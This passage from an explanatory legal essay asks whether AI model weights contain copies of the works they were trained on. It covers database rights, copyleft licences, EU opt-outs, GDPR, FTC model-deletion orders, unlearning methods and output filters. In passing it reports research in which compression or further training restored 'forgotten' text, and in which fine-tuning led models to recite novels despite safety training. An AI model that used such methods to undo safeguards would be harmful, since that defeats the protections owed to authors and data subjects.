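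The High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) records, however, that Getty pursued the claims until closing submissions, "at vast expense" and after substantial cross-examination of witnesses. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore dismissed the claims instead of letting Getty discontinue them. But she had the order state that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest that the court had decided them. The case is therefore no authority on databases for either side. Getty would also have struggled to bring a database claim over the weights, since it did not argue that they contained its photographs.

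No European court appears to have decided whether weights can infringe the database right. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* lists database claims in only three disputes: Getty's, BoligPortal's, and one brought by Dutch newspaper publishers against HowardsHome, a service that used AI to summarize articles. HowardsHome won partly because of the mining exception, and that case was not about weights either.

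### Whether the weights are themselves a database

A developer might want the database right for its own weights, to stop others from copying them. Whether the weights qualify for that right is a separate question from whether they infringe someone else's, since a database's contents can be transferred into something that is not a database.

Wolters Kluwer's 2024 blog post *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights may qualify as databases. The items in a database must be independent, meaning that they keep their informative value when separated. The post points out that a program can look up any single weight in the file. It also relies on *Verlag Esterbauer* (2015), in which the Court of Justice held that a topographical map can be a database, and that independence depends on whether the extracted material has value to an interested third party.

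The comparison between model weights and a map isn't convincing. A footpath's location still shows where the footpath is after someone takes it from the map, but a single weight is just a number, such as 0.0173, that means nothing without the other weights and the design of the network. People value the complete file, but the test applies to the separate items.

The investment requirement is a further obstacle, because training creates the weights. The post suggests that training merely collects and organizes numbers that already exist. By that reasoning, the football leagues would also have a protected database, since every team and date in a fixture list existed before the leagues combined them.

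Embedding stores are stronger candidates for the database right than model weights. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a document or other item, so that a program can find similar items. In a well-organized store, each embedding can be retrieved separately and traced to a particular document. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) says that such stores may qualify for the database right, but that developers mainly protect weights through trade secrets and contracts.

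### Facts and contracts in the United States

US law has no equivalent of the database right. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company in Kansas, Rural, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published a larger directory. Feist copied them anyway, including four fictitious listings that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Feist because names and telephone numbers are facts, an alphabetical list of them is not original, and effort alone does not qualify a work for copyright.

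If the developer had copied the Vienna database in the United States, the publisher could claim copyright in any original selection or arrangement, and in the wording of entries its pharmacists had written creatively enough. It could not claim copyright in the drug interactions themselves, no matter how many the weights contain or how much it cost to collect them.

A contract can fill part of this gap. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and resold access to the listings online, although the licence in the box prohibited commercial use. A federal appeals court enforced the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. The Vienna publisher could likewise use a contract to prohibit subscribers from training models on its database.

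American courts do not always enforce such terms, because federal copyright law overrides state contract claims that are too much like copyright claims. The lyrics website Genius sued Google, alleging that Google had broken its terms of service by copying its transcriptions of song lyrics, and in 2022 the Second Circuit rejected the suit for that reason.

The EU directive leaves contract law in place but voids any term that stops a lawful user from taking insubstantial parts of a protected, publicly available database. The Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that this limit does not apply to databases protected by neither copyright nor the database right. Football leagues may therefore have more freedom to restrict the use of their fixture lists by contract than the Vienna publisher has with its drug interaction data.

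A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. If the developer broke the publisher's subscription terms and then released the weights, the publisher could sue the developer for breach, but it would have no contract with the people who downloaded the model.

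## Whose consent each legal answer would require

Copyright, unlike a contract, binds people who never agreed to it. The legal status of a model's weights therefore affects what an author can prevent by refusing consent. Depending on that status, a novelist might be able to stop a company from training on her book, from publishing the finished weights, from both, or from neither.

Consent has to come from the copyright owner, who is often not the author. For example, a newspaper usually owns the articles its staff write and can license them for training even if the journalists object.

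### Four possible answers

The table shows whose permission a developer would need under each answer. The first three rows hold only if no defence, such as fair use, applies.

| If the law says that... | Collecting works and training on them | Storing, sharing and deploying the weights | What an owner can still stop after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights derive from every work trained on | Every owner | Every owner | Any use of the file |
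| weights are copies of memorized works only | Every owner | Owners of memorized works | Any use of the file while it contains her work |
| weights are neither, but training needs permission | Every owner | Nobody | Future training on her work |
| weights are neither, and training is lawful | Nobody, or in the EU only owners who have opted out | Nobody | Future training, where the law lets her opt out |

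Deploying a model should be treated like storing it because a computer has to load the weights into memory to run them, and US courts have treated software loaded into memory as a copy since *MAI v. Peak*. Outputs are a separate issue because a chatbot that recites a novel may infringe copyright under any of the four answers.

If weights are derivative works of everything in the training data, an owner has much more bargaining power after training than before it. If she refuses before training, the developer loses only one book out of millions, but a later refusal could block use of the whole model, because nobody can simply delete one book's influence from the weights. Some owners would have good reason to wait until the model is finished and valuable. A careful developer would therefore license everything in advance, which would rule out most of the web, since many of its authors are anonymous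 or impossible to reach.

If a model is a derivative work only of the works it has memorized, Meta would need J. K. Rowling's permission to distribute Llama 3.1 70B but, on current evidence, not Richard Kadrey's. A developer doesn't know before training whose permission it will need, so it might buy licences for the works its model is most likely to memorize, such as bestsellers and song lyrics, perhaps through a collecting society like GEMA that can license many works at once. Most of the money would then go to authors who are already well known.

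If weights are neither copies nor derivative works but training needs permission, the developer needs copyright holders' consent only for training. A developer that trained without it may owe damages for the copies made during training, but someone who later downloads the model doesn't need anyone's consent. The High Court's ruling in the Getty case comes close to this position for weights that have never contained a copy.

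If training is also lawful, an American author can't stop it by refusing consent, and she controls only access to her work. In *Bartz*, the judge excused training but not the library of pirated books, and Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. *Copyright Meets the Colossus*, an article in a University of Miami law review, takes the settlement as a sign that authors have real leverage and that a market for training licences is emerging. This seems too optimistic, because the leverage came from the piracy. Under the same ruling, a company that buys a used paperback and scans it needs no licence to train on it.

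Whether an owner can withdraw consent depends mostly on the licence. A negotiated licence may expire or allow termination. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so an author can stop offering her work under one, but people who already have it may keep using it on the same terms. The US Copyright Act also lets authors end many licences after 35 years, but derivative works already made under the licence can still be used on its terms. An author who had agreed to training might therefore find it harder to withdraw consent if the weights were a derivative work of her book.

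### Whether share-alike licences reach the weights

Share-alike licences are a harder case because the owner has already consented, on a condition. Wikipedia's text is under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA, which lets anyone copy and adapt it if they credit the source and release adaptations under the same licence. The GNU General Public License (GPL) sets a similar condition for software, which programmers call "copyleft", and also requires anyone who distributes a program to provide its source code.

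The share-alike condition has force only through copyright. Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) explain in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* that a user who ignores the condition loses the license's permission and becomes an ordinary infringer. A user who never needed permission can ignore the condition without infringing copyright.

CC BY-SA 4.0 applies its ShareAlike condition to "adapted material", which it defines as material based on the licensed work and modified "in a manner requiring permission" under copyright. Szkalej and Senftleben think a trained model is unlikely to qualify. They describe it as a giant collection of data points and vectors, and say the licence no longer applies unless these contain protected traces of the original.

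How their test applies to a model depends on which of the four answers is right. If weights derive from every work, practically every large language model is an adaptation of Wikipedia. If only memorized works count, the condition applies to models that have memorized share-alike text, which may still be a lot of models. For example, Cooper and colleagues found memorized Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2 32B, although some may be too short or too factual for copyright to protect. Under the other two answers, the condition does not apply to the weights.

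Even an infringing model would not automatically come under the GPL. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) says that automatic GPL coverage is not settled law. In an ordinary infringement case, the copyright owner asks for damages and an order to stop the infringement. The developer can then either release the weights under the GPL or stop distributing them.

The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, wants developers to give users the complete model, the training inputs, the training settings and the software. It holds a copyright in *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of its founder Richard Stallman, and says Anthropic's training data apparently included the book. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the foundation said in March 2026 that if it joined a lawsuit like *Bartz* and found a violation, it would ask for "user freedom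 as compensation". A developer might be willing to publish its own weights and code, but the training inputs include millions of other people's works, which it generally has no right to give away.

Applying the GPL to a model's weights also raises the question of what their source code would be. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. Most people who modify a model start from the finished weights, which suggests that the weights are their own source. But someone who wants to remove a bias that came from the training data would prefer to have the data.

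A developer might object that it can't license the weights under any terms, because no human author wrote them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, and that weights are less likely than source code to be copyrightable. Szkalej and Senftleben have a good answer for CC BY-SA. Under that licence, each person who receives an adaptation gets permission directly from the original author, so the condition can still apply even if the adapter added nothing that copyright protects. They cite in support a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a parody need not itself be original.

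Share-alike conditions would also fall unevenly on developers. They apply when someone shares a work publicly, and Terms.Law notes that most open-source licences likewise leave purely internal use alone. Meta, which publishes its Llama weights, would have to comply. Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights on its own servers, mostly would not. A rule meant to keep shared knowledge open would thus put the greatest burden on the companies that share their models. (The AGPL, a variant of the GPL, partly closes this gap for software by covering modified programs that people use over a network.)

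Some open-source developers think this is too lenient on companies. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, compares training data to the software libraries a program depends on. It argues that nobody would accept an open-source standard that ignored those libraries' licences. But a program normally includes its libraries or calls them when it runs, whereas a model can run without its training data, so the comparison works best for code that the model has memorized.

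### What happens when two licences conflict

Suppose a developer trains a model on Wikipedia, programs licensed under version 3 of the GPL, and the Linux kernel, which is available only under version 2. Suppose also that a court holds that the weights are an adaptation of all of them.

Creative Commons has declared CC BY-SA 4.0 compatible with GPL version 3, so an adaptation of Wikipedia text can be released under that version of the GPL, though an adaptation of a GPL program can't be released under CC BY-SA. If the developer had used just these two sources, it could therefore release the weights under GPL version 3. Adding the Linux kernel rules this out, because the kernel is licensed only under GPL version 2, and each version of the GPL requires the entire adapted work to be under that version. The developer would then need separate permission from some of the owners to publish the weights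 lawfully, and thousands of people own parts of the kernel.

Other combinations cause the same problem. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists re-releasing GPL material under another family of copyleft licence as an unresolved conflict, and adds that it is unsettled how such rules apply to AI models. The GPL also forbids extra restrictions, so a developer couldn't ban the use of the model for surveillance, for example.

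The conflict between share-alike licences is one of the better practical arguments against treating weights as an adaptation of every work in the training data. Authors who chose these licences wanted people to publish adaptations of their work, but together the licences would prevent anyone from publishing the weights.

If only memorized works count, there are fewer conflicts, but some remain. The GPL allows a distributor to put separate programs on one disc, each under its own licence. A developer could argue that a model holding a memorized kernel function and a memorized Wikipedia paragraph is a collection of this kind. But the works aren't separate in the file, since the same weights help to encode both.

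### Creative Commons' own position

Creative Commons gives developers both a legal analysis and cautious advice, and warns that the advice is probably stricter than the law requires. It advises developers who publicly share a model based on share-alike works to use the same licence for the model. If the data includes works under a non-commercial licence, it advises keeping every stage non-commercial, from copying the data to sharing the model. It also advises leaving out works whose licence forbids derivatives.

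Creative Commons licences apply only where the user needs permission under copyright. If an exception covers the training, none of their terms apply. If permission is needed, the non-commercial term applies to every use that needs it, while the other conditions apply only to public sharing. According to an older table in Creative Commons' *Content mining*, the 4.0 licences with a no-derivatives term allow people to make adaptations but not to share them. A company could therefore train a model on works under those licences, even if the weights were an adaptation, as long as it did not share the weights.

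Choosing a strict licence may therefore fail to keep AI companies away. Creative Commons (2025) called this "not an effective approach", because copyright often permits training anyway, and the restrictions may instead stop someone from translating the work. It reviewed this advice in September 2026 and kept it. *CC License Guidance* says the only way to guarantee no AI use is not to share the work. Creative Commons is also developing CC Signals, which *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* describes as a framework for communicating expectations about AI use, so its effect will depend largely on developers' willingness to follow them.

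Szkalej and Senftleben describe another option, using copyright more aggressively. In the EU, authors could opt out of data mining and then offer a licence that allows training only if the developer shares the model on the same terms. The obstacle is partly one of principle, because Creative Commons licences deliberately leave copyright exceptions intact, and this plan would have authors opt out of one to gain bargaining power.

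According to the same study, existing licences may already have some force when a company publishes a training dataset. The company is sharing the works in the dataset, so it may have to pass on the share-alike condition. If it doesn't, a developer who uses the dataset may lack the lawful access that the EU's mining exceptions require.

### Doe v. GitHub

The main American case about open-source code and AI has not settled any of this. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code, worked with OpenAI to build Copilot, a code-writing tool trained on public GitHub projects. Several anonymous programmers sued in 2022, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost verbatim without the author's name, copyright notice or licence terms.

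Three claims were left when the case reached the appeal court. One relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits removing copyright management information from a work. The other two were for breach of contract, so none of the three was for ordinary copyright infringement.

On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the DMCA claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026). The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of harm and so had the right to sue. But they held that Copilot does not remove information from an existing copy, because it creates new works that never contained that information.

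The programmers also had an "input" theory about the copies used for training, but the court refused to consider it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. The contract claims were not part of the appeal, so no court has decided whether Copilot breaches the GPL or similar licences.

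Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as a win for programmers and internet users. There is a good case for this view, since a broader rule could penalize anyone whose code happened to resemble someone else's and lacked a notice. The court ruled on outputs, not on training, although CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief on GitHub's side, claims in the title of its *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the court "saves AI training". As CCIA acknowledges, the decision is no blanket defence for AI-written code, and similarity between two programs can still be evidence that somebody removed a notice.

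The phrase "new works" is not a ruling on what the weights contain. If Copilot's weights hold a copy of a function, a programmer could argue that the function lost its notice when the developer made the copy. Another plaintiff can still raise this version of the input theory.

### Opting out under EU law

The EU's exception for commercial data mining lets developers mine works without the owners' consent unless the owners have opted out. Under Article 4(3) of Directive 2019/790, owners opt out by reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for works online. The developer then needs a licence.

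The usual method is a file called robots.txt, in which a website's operator lists the pages that automated programs should avoid. This works much better for website owners than for book authors. A novelist can't add a robots.txt file to a pirate library, and if a fan posts a chapter on a forum, the forum's operator controls the file there.

Courts have recently been fairly strict about the form an opt-out must take. In December 2025, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke, whose picture was in the LAION dataset. A stock photo website's terms had banned automated use, but in ordinary English, and the court was not persuaded that software could act on such a sentence in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. The Danish appeal court was similarly strict about BoligPortal's privacy policy.

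The Hamburg court's reasoning may help owners in newer cases, because it considered the technology of the time. Language models can now easily read a website's terms, and it would be strange for an AI company to say that its software can't understand "no data mining". But checking the terms of billions of pages is still slower and more error-prone than reading a standard file, so the Danish approach is easier to apply.

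The UK has not adopted a similar rule. In December 2024 its government proposed an exception for commercial mining with an opt-out. Rights holders objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

An opt-out made after training has little effect on an existing model. The exception depends on whether the owner had reserved her rights when the developer copied the work, so a later reservation doesn't make that copying unlawful. The later reservation should prevent the developer from copying the work again for its next model. But if the developer builds that model by training the old weights further, it may not need to copy the work again.

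A late opt-out adds little to an owner's rights over existing weights. On the Munich court's reasoning, the exception doesn't cover memorized works at all, so an owner whose work is in the weights doesn't need to have opted out. If the weights don't contain her work, the opt-out comes too late to affect them.

### Copyright duties under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. The companies must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules but not from these two duties.

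The Act's preamble says that the copyright policy should cover training anywhere, so that companies can't gain an advantage by training where the rules are looser. Preambles guide interpretation but don't create duties on their own, and this one probably doesn't extend an EU opt-out to copying in California.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that an official Code of Practice offers templates for documentation and copyright diligence. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise, among other things, to obey robots.txt, but signing is voluntary and Meta refused to do so.

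The summary is of limited use to an individual author. Under the European Commission's template, a large company names the main public datasets it used and lists the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. A newspaper can probably find itself there. A novelist whose book was in a pirated collection may be able to find out if the company names the collection, but a blogger with a small website may never know. Article 53 doesn't give any of them a right to refuse. The Commission enforces it, and an author who wants her work removed still has to rely on copyright.

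### Personal data in the weights

People who don't own any of the training data may also want a say, because the data is about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, whether or not copyright protects it. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using such data. Developers generally rely on another, their legitimate interests, because they can't ask everyone mentioned on the web. In May 2025, the Cologne Higher Regional Court declined to stop Meta from relying on this ground to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object.

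Withdrawing consent is simpler under data protection law than under copyright. A person may withdraw consent at any time, and the company can't make that consent irrevocable, though uses made before the withdrawal remain lawful. If the company relies on its legitimate interests instead of consent, the person can object. Either right would extend to the weights only if they contain personal data.

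In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data. A model breaks a name into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships, which, in the authority's view, no longer carry information about a particular person. The authority did not think extraction attacks proved otherwise. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model, and unlawful training would not make later use of the weights unlawful. This closely matches the copyright answer in which training requires permission but using the weights does not.

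The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, disagreed in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or get such data through ordinary queries. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If a model retains personal data, unlawful training may affect whether a company can lawfully deploy it.

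The French authority, CNIL, took the Board's approach in its guidance of July 2025. It expects developers to assess whether people can extract personal data from their models, and says that the GDPR will often apply because models memorize training data. But in September 2025, in a case about coded survey comments, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people behind it and not for one that can't. A weights file might similarly be personal data for a developer that still has the training set, but not for a company that only runs the model. That would be hard to argue if people could easily extract personal data from the model.

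The Board's test resembles the functional test that Lemley and Cooper propose for copies. Both depend on what people can realistically get out of a model, and neither implies that the weights contain everything in the training data. The result of either test can also change for an existing model when somebody invents a better attack.

But the two tests set very different thresholds. Suppose a model has memorized someone's private phone number, and a suitable prompt produces it once in 1,000 attempts. Text that appears this rarely is probably not a copy under the functional test, but the number is probably personal data under the Board's test, because an attacker could easily make 10,000 attempts and would get it about ten times. If the wrong numbers are scattered at random, the right one would stand out because it repeats, so the attacker wouldn't need to know it in advance.

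The copyright test is whether the model reproduces a substantial amount of an author's expression, so a correct paraphrase usually doesn't count. Under the GDPR, a paraphrase counts as much as a quotation if it reveals that a named person has HIV. One short fact like this is enough, and a filter that blocks long verbatim passages would not catch it.

The burden of proof also differs. An author who claims that the weights are a copy has to show that her work is in them, usually by extracting it, so a failed extraction leaves her without a case. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to be able to show the authorities why, with documents and test results, and it has little support for that claim if it never tried to extract anything from the model.

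## Unlearning, output filters and orders to destroy models

Besides money, a novelist who wins a case about an AI model may want her book removed from the weights, and a regulator may want the whole model deleted. Whether they are entitled to either remedy depends on the legal basis of the claim. To comply, the developer often has to rely on machine unlearning, a family of methods that try to remove the influence of chosen training data without full retraining.

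### Duties that depend on what the weights contain

Section 502 of the US Copyright Act lets courts forbid further infringement, and section 503 lets them order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies (quoted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship). In its complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* asked the court to use section 503 to order the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works" (quoted by Lemley and Cooper).

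A training set made partly of *Times* articles incorporates them, but a model does so only if it has memorized them. The section also covers moulds and other tools for making copies, so the newspaper could argue that a model that outputs its journalism is such a tool, even if the weights contain no copy. Both arguments require evidence of what the model can produce.

The Munich court's order against OpenAI also depends on content. It covers the lyrics in the models as well as in ChatGPT's answers. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges acknowledged that removing training data from a model is hard, but held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licences and retraining as ways to comply. A filter alone would deal only with the answers, since the lyrics would still be in the models.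 A licence from GEMA could cover both.

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can demand that a company erase their personal data, for example because they have withdrawn consent or the company processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include legal obligations and some research. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* notes that guidance from the European Data Protection Board lets people request deletion whenever a model includes their data. Regulators can also order deletion when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. People have also proposed deletion as a remedy for false outputs, such as ChatGPT's claim that a particular man was a murderer.

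### Duties that depend on how the developer got the data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models without asking what the models retained. Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, used customers' photos to develop facial recognition software for businesses and kept photos from people who had deactivated their accounts, according to JOLT Digest. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete any models developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2021).

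In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a claim that their weight-loss app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The FTC reports that they had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. They could keep data if the parents later consented. The order was the first of its kind under the US children's privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

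*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to a 2019 FTC order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data. The FTC has used it regularly since, including in 2024 against Avast, an antivirus company that had sold its users' browsing data.

Under the phrase "in whole or in part", a company must delete any model it trained on the data, even if nobody could recover a single photo from it. Kadrey lost on this theory in copyright law. The legal basis for requiring deletion is thin, however. As of 2025, Wilf-Townsend knew of no court that had ruled on model deletion and no statute specific to it. The Supreme Court held in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management*, that one of the FTC's main powers does not let it recover money for past violations. Wilf-Townsend argues that the FTC can still seek model deletion after this ruling, because the remedy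 is forward-looking and takes no money.

The FTC does not always ask for deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai to train facial recognition models. The settlement only barred misleading statements about privacy. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, then said it had deleted 3 million photos and any models trained on them. Clarifai would not say how long it had used the models, but deleting them nearly 12 years after it asked for the data does little to undo any benefit it had already gained.

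In copyright cases, remedies for improperly obtained data have so far not extended to model weights. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum notes that the remedy in *Bartz* covered Anthropic's stored datasets but not its models.

### Full and partial retraining

The surest way to remove a book's influence from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without the book. Meta reported using about 7 million hours of processor time to train Llama 3.1 70B. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, retraining that model once would cost about $14 million.

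A developer could save money by collecting deletion requests and retraining once for all of them, but the people who made the requests would have to wait. California's privacy law normally gives businesses 45 days to respond to a request, or 90 with an extension.

In 2021 the computer scientist Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining. The developer splits the training data into, for example, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. A deleted item has influenced only the model for its own shard, so the developer can retrain that model alone, on a twentieth of the data, and still guarantee that the item had no influence on the result.

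The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. If 50 deletions fall at random, the chance that they all miss a particular shard is (19/20)⁵⁰, or about 7.7 percent. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

20 × (1 − (19/20)⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5

Removing a single famous novel could also require retraining nearly everything, for example if 50 copies and long excerpts of the first *Harry Potter* book were scattered at random across the shards. The developer could avoid this by putting them all in one shard, but it would have to find them before training.

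Sharding is also poorly suited to language models, because each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) add in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can't apply such a method to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. The method therefore can't help a court dealing with today's models.

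### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the finished weights instead. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Ordinary training makes a passage more probable by lowering its loss, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the passages the model should forget. By itself this does nothing to protect the rest of what the model knows, so researchers usually have the program minimize a combination of two losses:

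L(retain) − λ × L(forget)

Here L(retain) is the average loss on text the model should keep, L(forget) is the average loss on text it should forget, and λ is the weight given to forgetting.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports results without the first term on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model has to forget either a set of BBC news articles or the *Harry Potter* books. Plain gradient ascent made Llama 2 7B forget almost everything it was supposed to, but the model's score for general ability also fell to about zero, so it would be expected to fail questions on any subject, including the texts it was meant to forget.

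### Whether forgotten text comes back

Adding the first term preserves more of the model's ability but also keeps the changes to the weights small, and small changes are easy to undo by accident. People who run open-weight models on their own computers often compress them by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, which takes four bits. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3. If unlearning moves it to 0.33, it still rounds to 0.3, so the compressed weight is the same as it would be without unlearning.

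*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that two common unlearning methods that adjust the whole model changed only 0.7 and 0.9 percent of the updated weights in Llama 3.2 1B by at least half the distance between the values allowed after compression. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, who reported the problem in 2024, found that models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general ability retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 percent after compression to four bits. Compression to eight bits undoes less of the unlearning because the allowed values are closer together.

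This is a serious weakness for legal purposes because a user could bring the text back without attacking the model, just by compressing it to fit on a laptop.

Newer unlearning methods hold up better when models are compressed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept memorization of the forgotten text low on both MUSE tests after four-bit compression. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of forgotten material at eight or four bits, although four-bit compression somewhat reduced the models' general ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a gap between what Llama 2 7B kept and what it forgot that was up to 8 percent wider than with an earlier method designed for the same problem. Compression therefore looks like a problem researchers can largely solve.

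Further training is a harder test of whether unlearning removed the information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had been put through unlearning for a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest, which could not be inferred from the retraining data. The models recovered 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining did not supply the tested facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

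Not every recovery proves this much, because a model can also learn a fact afresh. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, recommends comparing the unlearned model with a second model that never saw the material. Researchers give both models the same amount of retraining on related information and measure how fast they improve. If the unlearned model consistently improves faster, it probably kept some of the material. Its final score after unlimited retraining proves little, because any model can learn a text with enough training.

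Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse to recite books, seems to have a similar weakness. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, commercial models recited novels after further training.

The tests are also narrower than copyright law. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks check for exact or nearly exact matches. It describes earlier research in which models passed the standard tests but could still reproduce content derived from the unlearned work, such as fan fiction. A novelist may still have a claim over the outputs if the model can reproduce the novel's characters and plot after unlearning. The Llama models in these tests also have only one to seven billion weights, so the results may not apply to a much larger model that memorized a novel from dozens of copies.

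### Output filters

An output filter checks the model's output before the user sees it, without changing the weights. It might compare each answer with a list of protected texts, or use a second model to recognize a cartoon character. Developers can also screen prompts, or add a hidden instruction not to quote lyrics.

Filters are cheap and flexible. A speaker at the University of Washington School of Law pointed out that a company can use the same filter with many models and adapt it to each jurisdiction. For example, OpenAI could block the nine GEMA lyrics only in Germany.

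Output filters are also easy to get wrong. A filter that blocks any run of 50 matching tokens would let through a chapter in which every fortieth token differs. A stricter filter will start blocking reviews and parodies, which the law often allows.

A filter also needs a record of what to block. To stop a chatbot from giving out someone's phone number, the company may have to keep the number, even after a request to erase it. Similarly, a filter for a novel needs the text, or at least some kind of fingerprint of it.

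### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen, Cooper, Lemley, Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that "unlearning" now refers both to removing the effect of particular training data from the weights and to stopping a model from producing particular outputs. Achieving one of these aims doesn't guarantee achieving the other.

An output filter doesn't remove anything from a model, and they argue that removing material from the training data may not keep it out of the outputs. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model whose training images all have Creative Commons licences. Its developers left out unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. The model can still produce a recognizable Mickey Mouse when asked for one.

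With text too, a developer might delete every copy of a novel and still leave enough reviews, quotations and fan sites for the model to reproduce its best-known passages. If the developer deletes those as well, the model loses material that nobody had a right to remove, including criticism that fair use protects. A user can also paste an unlearned passage into the prompt and have the model work with it as before.

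Bogen and colleagues also warn against using retraining as evidence. A developer might train a second model without the plaintiff's book, get a similar output, and argue that the book did not cause the first one. But the data may contain other copies of the book, and even two models trained on identical data can give different answers to the same prompt.

### The case for imperfect unlearning

The best reply is that the law often requires less than computer scientists do. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) points out that the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. A company can therefore satisfy an erasure request by making the data anonymous, even if traces of it still influence the weights. The paper proposes a method that gives a formal privacy guarantee for the forgotten data with less computation than full retraining.

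EU case law offers some support for this. In a 2019 dispute between Google and the French data protection authority, the Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove the disputed links from its search results in EU countries and at least "seriously discourage" users there from finding them by other routes. Google did not have to remove the links worldwide or erase the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that output suppression closely resembles this.

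But the comparison is imperfect, because Google linked to web pages that other people had published, whereas a developer whose model has memorized a phone number holds the number itself.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, defend unlearning as a partial remedy. They want companies to use the more rigorous methods for legally significant requests and cheaper filters for everyday safety, and they argue that the severity of a remedy should match the harm. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, think unlearning could also help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, but only if researchers and policymakers first resolve several technical and legal questions.

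The two sides are closer than the title *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* suggests. The paper also says that judges should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and that massive fines for imperfect results would be unlikely.

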